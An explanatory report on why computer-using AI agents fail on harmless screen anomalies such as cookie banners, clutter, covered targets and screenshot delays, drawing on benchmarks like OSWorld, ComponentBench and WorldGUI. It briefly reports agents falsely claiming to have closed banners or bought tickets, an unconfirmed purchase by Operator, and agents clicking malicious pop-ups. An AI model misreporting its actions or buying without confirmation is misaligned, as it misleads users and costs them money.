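# Why computer-using AI agents fail on small anomalies, what operator-style modes changed, and how robustness is measured

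## How computer-using agents work and what counts as an anomaly

A computer-using agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its screen, much as a person does. Software shows the model the current page, the model chooses an action such as a click or a keystroke, and the software carries it out and shows the model the result. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent stops. OpenAI released one such agent, Operator, in January 2025. In this report, "operator-style mode" means any product mode since then in which a model trained to use computers operates a browser or computer for the user and can hand control back.

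Until about 2024, computer-using agents failed often, sometimes over something trivial such as a newsletter pop-up, a button that had moved, or a page that took four seconds to load. In this report, an *anomaly* is a harmless departure of this kind from the conditions the agent expects, not intended to mislead it.

### A train ticket and a cookie banner

Suppose a user asks an agent for a single train ticket from Leeds to York on Friday, leaving before nine. The agent opens the rail company's site, and its first view of the page shows two empty boxes for the stations, a date field and a Search button. The model works out that the departure station comes first and clicks on that box. The next view shows a cursor in the box, so the model types "Leeds". It then enters York and Friday, clicks Search, selects the 8.15 train and one adult, and reaches the payment page, where it should stop and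 ask the user. The whole task might take twelve actions.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model inside Operator, divides each turn into perception, reasoning and action. A screenshot is added to the model's context (the text and images it works from). The model then reasons in text about the next step, taking earlier screenshots and actions into account, and acts with a virtual mouse or keyboard.

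A cookie banner might slide up half a second after the page loads and cover the Search button. A person would click "Reject all" and carry on, but the agent can go wrong at every step of the turn. If the software took its screenshot before the banner appeared, the model plans without knowing the banner is there. If the screenshot does show the banner, the model may still try to click Search and hit the banner instead. It may also try to close the banner, miss by a few pixels, and hit "Manage preferences", which opens a larger window. The next turn is worse, because the click on Search left the page unchanged, and an agent that doesn't compare the two views will either look for a list of trains that isn't there or keep clicking.

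This trouble does occur on live websites. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) had paid volunteers give agents 109 tasks on the open web and mark the steps that went wrong. Three kinds of failure kept recurring, involving pop-up banners, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that sites use to keep automated visitors out) and direct jumps to web addresses. DeepSeek-R1, a model that takes in only text, could not identify the banners and consistently misreported having closed them. *Breaking the illusion* (2025), a study of consent forms on real sites, used a rule that makes the agent look for buttons such as "Reject All" or "Accept All" as soon as a page loads and click one. Such a rule covers only the obstacles its designers thought of, and clicking "Accept All" also gives consent on the user's behalf.

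### What the agent takes in and how it acts

A model can receive a web page in three forms. The first is the page's HTML, which the browser holds as a tree of nested elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). The second is the accessibility tree, a shorter text list drawn from the same source that gives each element's role (link, button), its text and a few properties, such as whether it can take keyboard focus. The third is a screenshot, which gives only pixels. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents, offers all three, and the paper's own agents used the accessibility tree. Each element in the tree has a number, so the agent can act by picking an item from the list. To add a product to a shopping basket, for example, it finds "Add to Cart" and outputs a click on element 1582.

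A model that works from pixels has to specify a point on the screen. *Grounding* is the step that turns an intended target, such as "the Search button", into the right element or coordinates. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude counts how many pixels it must move the cursor across and down, and training it to count accurately was critical. The same post compares Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook. Claude receives a series of still images, so it misses a notification that appears and disappears between two of them.

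Each form has drawbacks. A screenshot shows that the cookie banner covers the Search button, but the agent then has to click accurately on a small target. A list of elements gives the agent an exact reference to every button but may not show which buttons are covered. For desktop software, the list can also be very long. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *OSWorld*, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, that the raw accessibility tree ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). When they kept only each element's type, name, text, position and size, roughly 90% of single views fit within about 6,000 tokens.

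More input did not always help. In tests by Xie and colleagues, adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot raised GPT-4V's success rate from 5.26% to 12.17% but lowered Gemini-ProV's from 5.80% to 3.48%. In the *BrowserArena* votes, DeepSeek-R1, the text-only model that could not identify a banner, ranked first of five models. That ranking is weak evidence because it is based on only 109 votes, but it suggests that vision did not decide the outcome of most of those tasks.

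The *scaffold* is the software around the model that feeds it observations, executes its actions and limits its steps. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, stressed that Anthropic supplied no computer with its first version, so the developer had to provide the machine and send the model its screenshots. At every step, BrowserUse, the scaffold behind *BrowserArena*, gives the model the task, the previous steps, the current address, the open tabs and a numbered list of page elements. If the model can take images, it also gets a screenshot with the same numbers drawn on it. The model must then judge whether its last goal was met, note what it has done so far, and give its next goal and the actions to take. An agent that has just clicked on a covered Search button should catch the mistake when it judges whether its last goal was met.

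Scaffolds also set budgets. *AI Agent Systems*, a survey by Xu (2026), lists limits on time, tokens, calls to outside tools and permissible side effects. The limit that matters most in benchmark results is the *step limit*, the number of actions after which the run ends even if the task is unfinished. Xie and colleagues set it at 15. The ticket takes twelve actions on a clean page, and a missed click on the banner followed by an unwanted preferences window can use up the remaining three.

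### From recorded scripts to ChatGPT agent

People automated clicks on web pages long before language models could. A tester recorded a session and the computer replayed it. For each step, the script stored a locator, which is a property of the element such as its identifier, text or path through the page code. A recorded script for the train ticket would look for the button by one such property and break when a developer changed that property. *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Tonella, 2016) classified 1,065 breakages across 453 versions of popular web applications. Kluge and Stocco (2025), citing earlier research, note that locators are the main cause of this fragility.

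A language model can look for "the Search button" whatever its identifier, and in 2023 many people wired GPT-4 and its predecessor into open-ended loops, of which AutoGPT was the best known. *WebArena*, published that July, tested agents built in a similar way. Its benchmark has 812 tasks and working copies of four kinds of site (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system), along with a map, a calculator, a notepad and reference works such as Wikipedia. Programs check the result, such as whether an order exists or a post went up, regardless of the route the agent took. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks.

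In those first runs, Zhou and colleagues told the models to stop if a task looked impossible, and GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Removing that instruction raised its score from 11.70% to 14.41%. The older GPT-3.5 tended to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run past the step limit. Zhou and colleagues hosted the sites themselves to keep out CAPTCHAs and unpredictable content changes, which would have made comparisons between agents unfair. The agents were therefore weak even on clean pages, and anomalies explain very little of GPT-4's low score.

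*OSWorld* followed in April 2024 and tested agents on whole computers. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset, and cover web browsing, email, office documents, image editing and work across several programs. Many start with files and windows already open. Students who had basic computer skills but did not know the software completed 72.36% of the tasks. The best model completed 12.24% using the accessibility tree, and no model completed more than 5.80% using screenshots alone.

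Anthropic opened computer use to developers on 22 October 2024, in a public beta it described as "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Claude scored 14.9% on *OSWorld* from screenshots, against 7.7% for the next best screenshot-based model. Claude scored 22.0% when allowed more steps, according to the trade site PPC Land. The model was the same in both cases, so such scores depend on both the model and its scaffold.

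OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025. Its model was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and scored 38.1% on *OSWorld* at launch. Operator worked from the pixels on the screen, used a virtual mouse and keyboard, and asked the user to handle login details and CAPTCHAs. On 17 July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced its successor, which added a text-based browser and a command line to the visual browser and let the user take over the browser at any time. OpenAI said it would close the separate Operator site within weeks, and has since marked the ChatGPT agent post as outdated.

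The early scores are also out of date. The *OSWorld* website announced a corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 and OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Small changes can also disrupt the benchmark itself. According to a notice on the website, eight of the original tasks depend on Google Drive and may fail to start when a network address changes, so testers may leave them out and run the other 361.

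### Where an anomaly enters the loop

Researchers describe the loop formally as a partially observable Markov decision process. The name is forbidding and the idea is simple. At each moment t the computer and everything connected to it are in some *state* s. The agent never gets the whole of it. In the ticket example the state includes whether the server is still holding the seat and whether the login has expired, and neither may show on the page. What the agent does get is a partial *observation* o, the screenshot or the list of elements. It chooses an *action* a, and a *transition* rule T turns the old state and the action into the new state:

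s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

At the end, a reward function checks whether the final state is the one the user wanted. In *WebArena* the transition is deterministic, so the same click in the same state always has the same result. On a live rail site, the same click on Search may bring up trains, a spinning wheel or an error page, depending on events outside the agent's browser.

With these terms one can say where an anomaly does its damage. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, took the *OSWorld* tasks and added nine everyday disturbances, which they sort by the part of the loop affected:

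| Part of the loop | Disturbances |
|---|---|
| Observation | pop-ups, changed screen resolution, marks on the screen, subtitles, overlapping programs |
| Transition | an accidental click, a program that minimises itself |
| State | a lost network connection, a demand for login verification |

The sorting is useful but imperfect. Pop-ups count as visual disturbances here, which fits a pop-up in a corner of the screen. But the cookie banner on the rail site also intercepts the click meant for Search, so it changes the transition as well as the picture. Delay is missing from the nine, although *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) cites earlier findings that web automation is sensitive to content that loads late. A slow page mostly harms the observation, because the screenshot is out of date by the time the agent acts.

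Deliberate attacks can look just like anomalies. A fake warning window and a cookie banner may appear in the same part of the screen and differ only in their makers' intent. *WAREX* (2025), which tests web agents under ordinary failures such as network errors and broken page scripts, also exposed three agents to malicious pop-ups, and even the best of them clicked 87% of the time. Such results belong to security research and fall outside this report's subject. Sun and colleagues instead distinguish corruption robustness, where the task stays the same but its surroundings are disturbed, from adversarial robustness, where the task itself is risky because it involves, for example, illegal acts or leaks of private data. A deceptive pop-up that appears during a harmless task, such as buying a train ticket, fits neither definition well, which is a reason to classify by intent.

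Some cases are hard to classify by intent. CAPTCHAs and login pages are deliberate, but they count as anomalies because their purpose is to check who is visiting. They differ from a banner in that the agent should usually give the user control, and the site's owner would not accept a clever way past the check as recovery. A consent banner whose designer has hidden the refusal button is closer to the limit of what counts as an anomaly, since the designer does intend to steer people.

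### Capability, robustness and reliability

*Capability* is how often an agent succeeds when there are no anomalies, and *robustness* is how much of that success it keeps when there are. Testers measure robustness by deliberately introducing an anomaly, called a *perturbation*, and dividing the success rate with it by the success rate without it. The result is the *retention ratio*. An agent that buys 80 tickets out of 100 on the clean rail site and 40 when the banner is there has a ratio of 0.5. A less capable agent that goes from 50 to 45 has a ratio of 0.9, and it buys more tickets than the first agent when the banner is there, as it is for real customers.

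In an early experiment of this type, Xie and colleagues chose 28 *OSWorld* tasks on which their GPT-4V agent did fairly well, with a 50.79% success rate, and began each one with the window moved, shrunk to its smallest size or surrounded by irrelevant programs. Performance fell by 60% to 80%. Given the starting rate, this must be a relative fall, which implies a success rate of about 10% to 20% and a retention ratio of 0.2 to 0.4. Some of the drop may come from how the tasks were chosen. If the 50.79% comes from the same runs used to pick them, luck inflated it, and the agent would have scored lower on a repeat even with the windows unchanged. But luck could hardly explain most of a fall this large.

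*Reliability* is a broader term than robustness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They argue that all four are independent of raw capability, and they exclude attacks, as the definition of anomaly above does. An agent that buys the ticket on one run and fails on the next, with an identical page, is inconsistent. An agent that confidently reports buying a ticket when it hasn't has poor predictability, because the user can't tell which reports to check. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how bad a failure is. A non-refundable ticket for the wrong day is worse than an empty basket because it costs the user money and not just a minute. The incidents they cite include a purchase that Operator made without the user's confirmation.

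A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures follow a pattern. For example, two agents may each complete half of their ticket purchases. One fails on every site that shows a cookie banner and succeeds everywhere else, so its user soon learns to close the banner first. The other fails about half the time on any site.

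## Finding the right target on a disturbed screen

An agent that fails on every site with a cookie banner may have chosen the right button each time but clicked in the wrong place. Grounding turns the model's choice, such as "Reject all", into a location on the screen. The scaffold captures the screen and scales the image to suit the model. The model finds the button in the image or in a list of elements, and answers with coordinates or an element number. The scaffold then turns the answer into a mouse click. An anomaly can disrupt any of these steps, and agents that work from pixels fail at different steps from agents that work from a list of elements.

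### From screenshot to click

A mistake in scaling moves every click the agent makes. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, tested agents on the controls that make up modern web pages, such as menus, sliders and date pickers. Their browser window measured 1280 by 720 pixels, but they sent Claude Opus 4.6 an image of 1024 by 768, following Anthropic's advice on size. This squeezed the page sideways and stretched it vertically, so the scaffold needed a separate factor for each direction to convert the model's answer back:

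x(screen) = x(model) × 1280/1024

y(screen) = y(model) × 720/768

Suppose "Reject all" is centred at (900, 540) on the real screen. In the scaled image it is at (720, 576), so a model that locates it exactly will return those coordinates. The formulas convert them back to (900, 540). A scaffold that skipped the conversion would click 180 pixels too far left and 36 too low. One that used the horizontal factor for both directions would compute a vertical coordinate of 720 and miss the window.

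Models also differ in the units they use for coordinates. GPT-5.4 gives them in pixels, while the Gemini and Qwen models that Guan and colleagues tested use a grid from 0 to 1000, where the same button is at about (703, 750). The scaffold has to interpret each model's coordinates using the right convention.

To produce the coordinates, a model of this kind writes them as text. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026), in *WinDeskGround*, express this as a product of probabilities:

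P(y | S, x) = P(y₁ | S, x) × P(y₂ | S, x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | S, x, y₁, …, y_(L−1))

Here S is the screenshot, x is the instruction and y₁ to y_L are the pieces of text that make up the answer. Each piece depends on the screenshot, the instruction and the text already written. If two similar buttons are on the screen, the model may give some probability to each position, but the first digits it writes largely determine which one it clicks. The click succeeds if the resulting point falls inside the target button's rectangle.

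An agent that reads the accessibility tree writes an element's number instead of estimating its position, and the scaffold looks up where the element is. *Set-of-Marks* applies the same idea to screenshots by drawing numbered boxes on them. With either method, the model can still pick the wrong number.

Inaccurate clicking was a serious weakness of agents in 2024. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed *OSWorld* runs by GPT-4V agents and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had written a sound plan in its comments. Some of those runs will have had other faults too, so accurate clicks alone might not have made all of them succeed.

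### Resolution, overlays and renamed buttons

Shrinking a screenshot makes clicks less accurate even when the scaffold converts coordinates correctly, because the targets become smaller. A close button 16 pixels wide on a 2560-pixel-wide screen is only 6.4 pixels wide in a 1024-pixel-wide image. If the model aims 4 pixels to the side of the button's centre in the small image, the click lands 10 pixels from the centre on the real screen and misses, because the button extends only 8 pixels either side.

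Xie and colleagues tested how resolution affects agents by shrinking *OSWorld* screenshots from their original 1920 by 1080 pixels to several smaller sizes. Agents that gave coordinates did better at higher resolutions. With Set-of-Marks, performance improved when the image shrank to 768 by 432 and fell only when it shrank further. This is consistent with how Set-of-Marks works, since the agent picks a numbered label and has to read the screen but not estimate coordinates. But the test used only a tenth of the benchmark, about 37 tasks, and agents at the time could complete only a handful of them, so one or two lucky runs could have produced the pattern.

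An overlay affects pixel agents and element agents differently. When the cookie banner covers Search, a pixel agent can't see the button, which gives it a reason to deal with the banner. An element agent may still find Search in its list and choose it. Depending on the scaffold, the click goes either to the button's position, where the banner intercepts it, or straight to the button through the page's code, bypassing the banner in a way a human visitor's click couldn't. If the banner instead pushes the page down after the agent has looked, the pixel agent's coordinates point to whatever has moved into that spot. The element agent's number for Search usually still refers to the button, unless the page has since rebuilt its elements.

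Renaming a control causes agents less trouble than it caused recorded scripts, because a language model can match a label such as "Search" or "Find trains" by meaning. When the picture and the code disagree, the effect depends on the kind of agent. If a designer replaces the word with a magnifying glass and supplies no text for it, a pixel agent can recognise the icon, but an agent relying on the tree alone gets a button without a name. If a developer changes only the hidden name, a pixel agent is unaffected. *ComponentBench* did not test renamed controls, so these effects are inferred from how the agents work, and its results don't show how large they are.

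Those results do show that a list can leave out something the agent needs. For example, when a task involved the bar that users drag to resize two panes, success depended on whether the page listed that bar as a control. People needed 1.3 actions on average for these tasks, and agents passed 38.3% of them.

### What clutter costs

*ComponentBench* contains 2,910 short tasks built from 97 types of control, and a program checks the final state of the page. In one task, the page has three similar small tables, headed Orders, Invoices and Payouts, and the agent must filter only the invoices. Guan and colleagues gave each agent at most 20 steps and ran the tasks in several modes. In pixel mode, the model received a screenshot and answered with coordinates. In accessibility-tree mode, it also received the tree and answered with an element's number.

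Averaged across models, medium clutter lowered the pass rate by 14.3 percentage points in pixel mode and by 0.2 points in tree mode. Guan and colleagues write both drops with a percent sign, but they are points rather than relative falls, because the reported gap between the two modes widened from 10 to 24, and 10 + 14.3 − 0.2 is 24.1.

GPT-5.4 shows how far clutter can change the choice between modes:

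| GPT-5.4 | No clutter | Medium clutter | Change in points | Cluttered ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 86.1% | 72.6% | −13.5 | 0.84 |
| Accessibility tree | 81.6% | 82.3% | +0.7 | 1.01 |

A developer who compared the two on clean pages would choose pixels, and would then give up almost ten points on cluttered ones.

The last column isn't quite a retention ratio, because it compares 1,751 uncluttered tasks with 339 different tasks that had medium clutter. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since GPT-5.4's drop of 13.5 points has a margin of error of about 5 either way. A more serious worry is that the cluttered tasks were harder for other reasons, because the instructions for writing the benchmark listed clutter as one way to make a task hard. But if they were harder in general, tree agents should have done worse on them too. Tree agents' average pass rate falls from 87.7%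 on the easiest tier of tasks to 71.4% on the hardest, yet it was almost as high with medium clutter as without. The remaining possibility is that cluttered pages had other features that cause problems only for pixel agents. Tight spacing may be one, since it lowered pixel agents' pass rate by 13.6 points and tree agents' by 4.5.

The tree agents' advantage could come from reading the tree or from choosing a target by number instead of giving coordinates. Set-of-Marks helps to separate the two, because it gives the model numbered boxes without the tree's text. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of tasks with the tree, 78.5% with Set-of-Marks and 48.9% with pixels. Its pass rate fell 4.6 points without the text and another 29.6 when it had to give coordinates, so aim was the main problem for this model. GPT-5.4 passed 81.5% with the tree, 77.0% with Set-of-Marks and 83.8% with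 pixels. The numbered boxes may only add clutter for a model that can already aim well.

Pixel agents' mistakes are often small. In one task, GPT-5 mini had to drag "Editor" from one list of roles to another, but it grabbed the row above and moved "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" too but never put "Admin" back, so the task failed. Guan and colleagues use mistakes like this, where an agent acts on a neighbouring or similar-looking item, to explain why clutter makes agents perform worse.

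The BrowserUse scaffold, which allows up to four actions per step, had the highest pass rate for every model tested in all the modes, and medium clutter lowered that rate by only 0.8 points. But it passed just 29.7% of drag-and-drop tasks, because its commands couldn't reproduce a real drag. Set-of-Marks agents passed 31.8% of these tasks, pixel agents 57.4%, and tree agents 72.1%. The tree isn't always an advantage, though. Guan and colleagues found 52 tasks that pixel agents usually passed and tree agents usually failed, and 123 with the opposite result.

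These pass rates may understate what the products can do. Guan and colleagues accessed the GPT models through OpenAI's general chat interface rather than its computer-use interface, and their browser showed no cursor.

### Why twelve windows did little harm

Zhao and colleagues found a result that seems to contradict this. They pasted real screenshots of single windows together into crowded Windows desktops, then gave a model one instruction per image and checked whether its click landed on the target. When they increased only the number of windows, the accuracy of the three best models (UGround, UI-TARS-1.5 and InfiGUI-G1, which all work from pixels) stayed between 70% and 80% with as many as 12 windows open. OS-Atlas stayed around 50%, and SeeClick was below 20%.

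"Clutter" covers two different conditions here. Zhao and colleagues added windows but left the target fully visible, and each window kept its own frame and contents. In *ComponentBench*, the extra material is on the same page as the target and can include near-copies of it, such as the three small tables. A model that can find the right window among many may still confuse two rows of a list.

The tests also require different amounts of work. Zhao and colleagues told the model what to click and scored a single click. A *ComponentBench* agent has to work out the clicks and get the page into the right final state, which took people 2.7 actions on average. Small losses of accuracy compound over several clicks. If each click succeeds 95% of the time, three in a row succeed 86% of the time (0.95³), and at 90% per click the figure is 73% (0.90³). These results happen to be close to GPT-5.4's two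 pixel scores. The calculation ignores retries, which the agents were allowed, but it shows that a five-point loss per click, too small to stand out among scores between 70% and 80%, can lower the success rate for a whole task by 13 points.

The papers also tested different kinds of models. Zhao and colleagues tested five open models built for finding things on screens, while most of those in *ComponentBench* are general-purpose. UI-TARS-1.5 is the only model in the papers' main results that took both tests under the same conditions. It held up well among the windows but passed only 12.6% of the *ComponentBench* tasks. Being good at locating a described target is evidently not enough for an agent to complete even a short task.

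### Targets that are partly covered

Covering the target reduced accuracy far more than crowding the screen around it. The three best models in *WinDeskGround* hit more than 75% of fully visible targets, but fewer than 20% when only 30% to 50% of the target showed. One task was to find the "Paste" option in a menu that another window partly covered. A person could still read part of the word and see half the icon, but UGround clicked a similar, fully visible icon elsewhere.

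When Zhao and colleagues combined the disturbances, accuracy fell steadily. InfiGUI-G1 scored above 80% with a single window, 61.6% with four to six windows and a target at least 80% visible, and 21.4% with eight to twelve windows and a target 50% to 70% visible. The best models scored about 10% or 11% on the hardest desktops. The labels are less reliable there, since a check found the marked rectangle accurate in only 79.6% of the hardest cases. But even if the best model had clicked correctly in every mislabeled case, its score would be about 31%.

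A person can move a window that covers a button, but a model tested on still images can't, so *WinDeskGround* measures only how well a model locates targets that are still visible. Agents could rearrange windows in the *OSWorld* window experiment, where GPT-4V's success rate fell by 60% to 80%, but they did so poorly. *OSWorld* reports that they sometimes switched to the right window but failed to enlarge it before continuing, and got stuck on other things. The agent used Set-of-Marks, which labels screen elements with numbered boxes, so it didn't have to estimate coordinates. These labels don't help when a button is beneath another program or outside the visible part of a window shrunk to its smallest size.

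The experiment dates from 2024 and provides little evidence of how well current models would do. It does explain why answering with numbers protected agents in *ComponentBench* but not in *OSWorld*. The clutter in *ComponentBench* surrounded the target, while some of the disturbances in *OSWorld* hid it.

### When the surroundings disappear

If clutter is harmful, removing everything except the target should help. Wu, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *OS-SPEAR*, using 1,000 Android screenshots and 22 agents, all trained or adapted to operate devices. Each agent had to choose one action per screenshot. In one test, they blacked out random parts of the screen but left the correct target untouched. In another, they cropped the image to an area that contained the target. They also added random noise to the pixels.

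Averaging the published results over the 22 agents gives these success rates:

| Condition | Mean success | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.7% | 1.00 |
| Other elements blacked out | 52.0% | 0.89 |
| Cropped | 54.6% | 0.93 |
| Heaviest noise | 55.6% | 0.95 |

Blacking out the surroundings did the most harm, although it also removed possible distractions. An agent seems to use the rest of the screen to work out which page it is on and what a button is for. A bare "OK" could confirm a purchase or dismiss a message, and the agent can only tell which from the text around it. This counts against having the scaffold reduce clutter by sending the model only a small area around the likely target.

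Wu and colleagues conclude that agents rely heavily on a complete image and that noise, which leaves the layout intact, does much less damage. The averages support this for blacking out the surroundings, but those for cropping and the heaviest noise are only a point apart. Blacking out the surroundings also affected agents differently. UI-TARS-72B fell from 56.9% to 44.9%, while GLM-4.5V fell from 58.0% to 57.2%. Black rectangles are rare on real phones, so some of the loss may come from showing agents screens unlike any in their training.

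### Aiming at the wrong thing

An agent can also accurately target something unrelated to its task. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang et al., 2024) tested ten models on 1,198 screenshots with added content that was irrelevant but non-malicious, including pop-ups, invented search results and chat messages that suggested another action. GPT-4o chose correctly in 74.3% of cases and followed the distraction in 9.1%. Most of its other answers matched no available action.

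Ma and colleagues then listed the available actions as text, which should have fixed the errors if the models had only had trouble finding the buttons. On the pop-up screens, GPT-4o's invalid answers fell from 6.8% to 0.9%, but it followed the pop-up in 26.0% of cases, up from 6.5%, and its correct choices fell from 86.6% to 73.0%. GPT-4V's correct choices rose from 67.4% to 83.3%, but it also followed the pop-up more often, in 16.3% of cases, up from 6.6%. The list helped both models name a real button but didn't make either less likely to choose the wrong one.

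Pop-ups are difficult for agents because the right action looks unrelated to the user's goal. If the user wants to browse a shop, the correct button is "No thanks", but a model that selects buttons by how closely they relate to the goal won't find a match in the pop-up. Ma and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is why a training method that reduced distraction in chats did little for pop-ups.

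These models are old, but newer ones have the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues also gave their 22 agents screens with ordinary anomalies, such as sudden pop-ups and lost connections, and the agents chose the correct action in 16% to 64% of cases. The best of them, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was right in 87% of cases when the disturbance was a pop-up or similar lure designed to attract a click. Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary anomalies are harder to distinguish from the rest of the screen. However, they assembled the cases from earlier datasets, so differences between the screens may explain part of the gap.

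## Noticing that the screen is not in the expected state

An agent can click the Search button accurately and still get no list of trains because the page hadn't finished loading. If it then plans its next step as though the list had appeared, the error is in its *state tracking*, the record it keeps of what it has done and what condition the computer is in.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The agent's record and the real state of the computer can come apart in four ways:

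| Mismatch | Example on the rail site | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| An action had no effect | The click on Search arrives too early and the page ignores it | Wait, then click again |
| Something changed that the agent did not cause | The session expires and a login page replaces the list of trains | Hand over to the user, then return to the task |
| The task began from an unusual state | The form still holds a return journey from an earlier visit | Correct the form before going on |
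| The screen changed between observation and action | A banner pushes the page down while the model is choosing, and the click lands on an advert | Go back and look again |

A single screenshot often has more than one possible explanation. Suppose the agent clicks "Standard class" and the page looks the same as before. If the site ignored the click, the agent should click again. If the site is slow, the agent should wait. If standard class was already selected, there is nothing to fix.

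Agents that misread an unchanged screen tend to repeat the same action. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of phone agents in which 72.3% of the failures across 1,265 task executions were runs that timed out after repeated, ineffective actions. Some of those runs may not have begun with an anomaly, since a badly aimed click also leaves the screen unchanged. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compares agents that use the screen with agents that type commands, and lists poor self-checking as one of three recurring errors among agents that use the screen.

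### Starting from a half-finished task

Benchmarks usually start each task from a single clean state, but people often ask for help halfway through a job. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the *WorldGUI* benchmark to cover such cases. It has 111 base tasks in ten desktop and web applications, including PowerPoint, File Explorer and the VLC video player. They made 500 versions of these tasks with the same goals but different starting states by running a short script before the agent starts, and they checked by hand that each was still solvable.

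There are three types of alteration. "Add-step" versions leave the computer somewhere unrelated, so the agent has to find its way back. "Trim-step" versions have part of the work done already, and "adjust-step" versions make a small change, such as selecting a different tab. In one example, the script opens a dropdown menu that the task requires. An agent that doesn't notice the menu is already open will follow its plan and click it again, which closes it.

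The best agent was the team's own, running on GPT-5.1, and it completed 205 of the 500 altered tasks. The paper gives results by type of software, and adding them up produces these totals:

| Agent | Base tasks | Altered tasks | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-Act (GPT-4o) | 13.5% | 7.4% | 0.55 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23.4% | 9.8% | 0.42 |
| Claude Computer Use (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 39.6% | 20.0% | 0.50 |
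| Agent S2 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 45.0% | 31.8% | 0.71 |
| WorldGUI-Agent (GPT-4o) | 43.2% | 22.2% | 0.51 |
| WorldGUI-Agent (GPT-5.1) | 67.6% | 41.0% | 0.61 |
| People | 91.9% | 83.8% | 0.91 |

Every agent lost a larger share of its success than people did. Some of that loss comes from longer tasks rather than poor state tracking. Add-step versions require extra work, and the GPT-5.1 agent did worst on them, completing 34.1%. Task length is a less likely explanation for its result on trim-step versions, which leave less to do. An agent that recognised which steps were already done should have found these easier, but it completed only 52.1% of them, against 67.6% of the base tasks. The comparison is rough, because the trimmed versions may come from longer tasks, and the published counts for the three types add up to 504 rather than 500.

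WorldGUI-Agent adds three checks to Plan-Act, a simple agent that plans and then acts. A Planner-Critic reviews the plan. Before each step, a Step-Check examines the screen and decides whether to carry out, change or skip the step. After each action, an Actor-Critic compares the screenshots from before and after, and tries up to three times to correct any error.

With GPT-4o, these checks tripled the success rate on both altered and base tasks, so the retention ratio hardly changed. Removing only the Step-Check lowered the success rate by 13.5 points on base tasks and 4.6 on altered ones, although this check is meant to detect when the screen doesn't fit the plan. The checks evidently made the agent more capable, but there is little sign that they made it more robust to an unusual starting state.

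### The gap between looking and clicking

Even an accurate picture of the screen can go out of date while the model is choosing its next action. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between capturing a screenshot and sending the resulting mouse or keyboard input, using Claude Opus 4.6 on ten *OSWorld* tasks in an Ubuntu virtual machine. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With only ten tasks and a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds, the true mean could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 9 seconds. Even the shortest delay is long enough for a cookie banner to appear.

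To see how the risk builds up, suppose that something on the screen changes unexpectedly once a minute on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one change during a gap of Δ seconds is then

P = 1 − e^(−Δ/60)

For a gap of 6.51 seconds, P, the chance that the screen changes, is about 10%. Buying the train ticket takes twelve actions, so the gaps add up to 78 seconds and the chance of at least one change rises to 73%. Most changes would be harmless, such as a clock updating, but a single change under the cursor can make the agent click the wrong thing.

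Xu's concern was security, since an attacker could exploit the gap, but the remedy also applies to accidents. Just before a click, the software takes a fresh screenshot and compares it with the one the model saw. It cancels the click if any of these tests fails:

- The 160-by-160-pixel square around the click point must still look nearly the same, with a similarity score of at least 0.92, where 1 means identical.
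- No more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere may have changed.
- No new window may have a title containing a word such as "alert" or "warning".

The check added less than a tenth of a second and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. But 30 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%, and Xu chose the thresholds for a desktop where little moves.

The check lowered success rates on web pages that change by themselves, such as live dashboards and games. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, tested it on 49 tasks with such pages. Success fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with one model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with another. They attribute this to the check's inability to tell a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

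The proposed alternative, NightWatch, is a small model that watches the screen continuously while the main agent works. It can interrupt the agent's reasoning when a dialog appears, cancel a click whose target has disappeared, and end the pause after an action once the page has settled. Scaffolds normally use a fixed pause, which ranges from 0 to 10 seconds across *OSWorld*'s official agent scripts. Too long a pause wastes time, while too short a pause leads to a *premature observation*, a screenshot of a page that is still loading.

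On 100 *OSWorld* tasks, 9.6% of an unmodified agent's steps involved a premature observation. *Stale actions*, which were valid on the screen the agent saw but no longer valid when it acted, made up 17.4% of steps. NightWatch cut these figures to 2.6% and 8.3%, and tasks took 8% less time.

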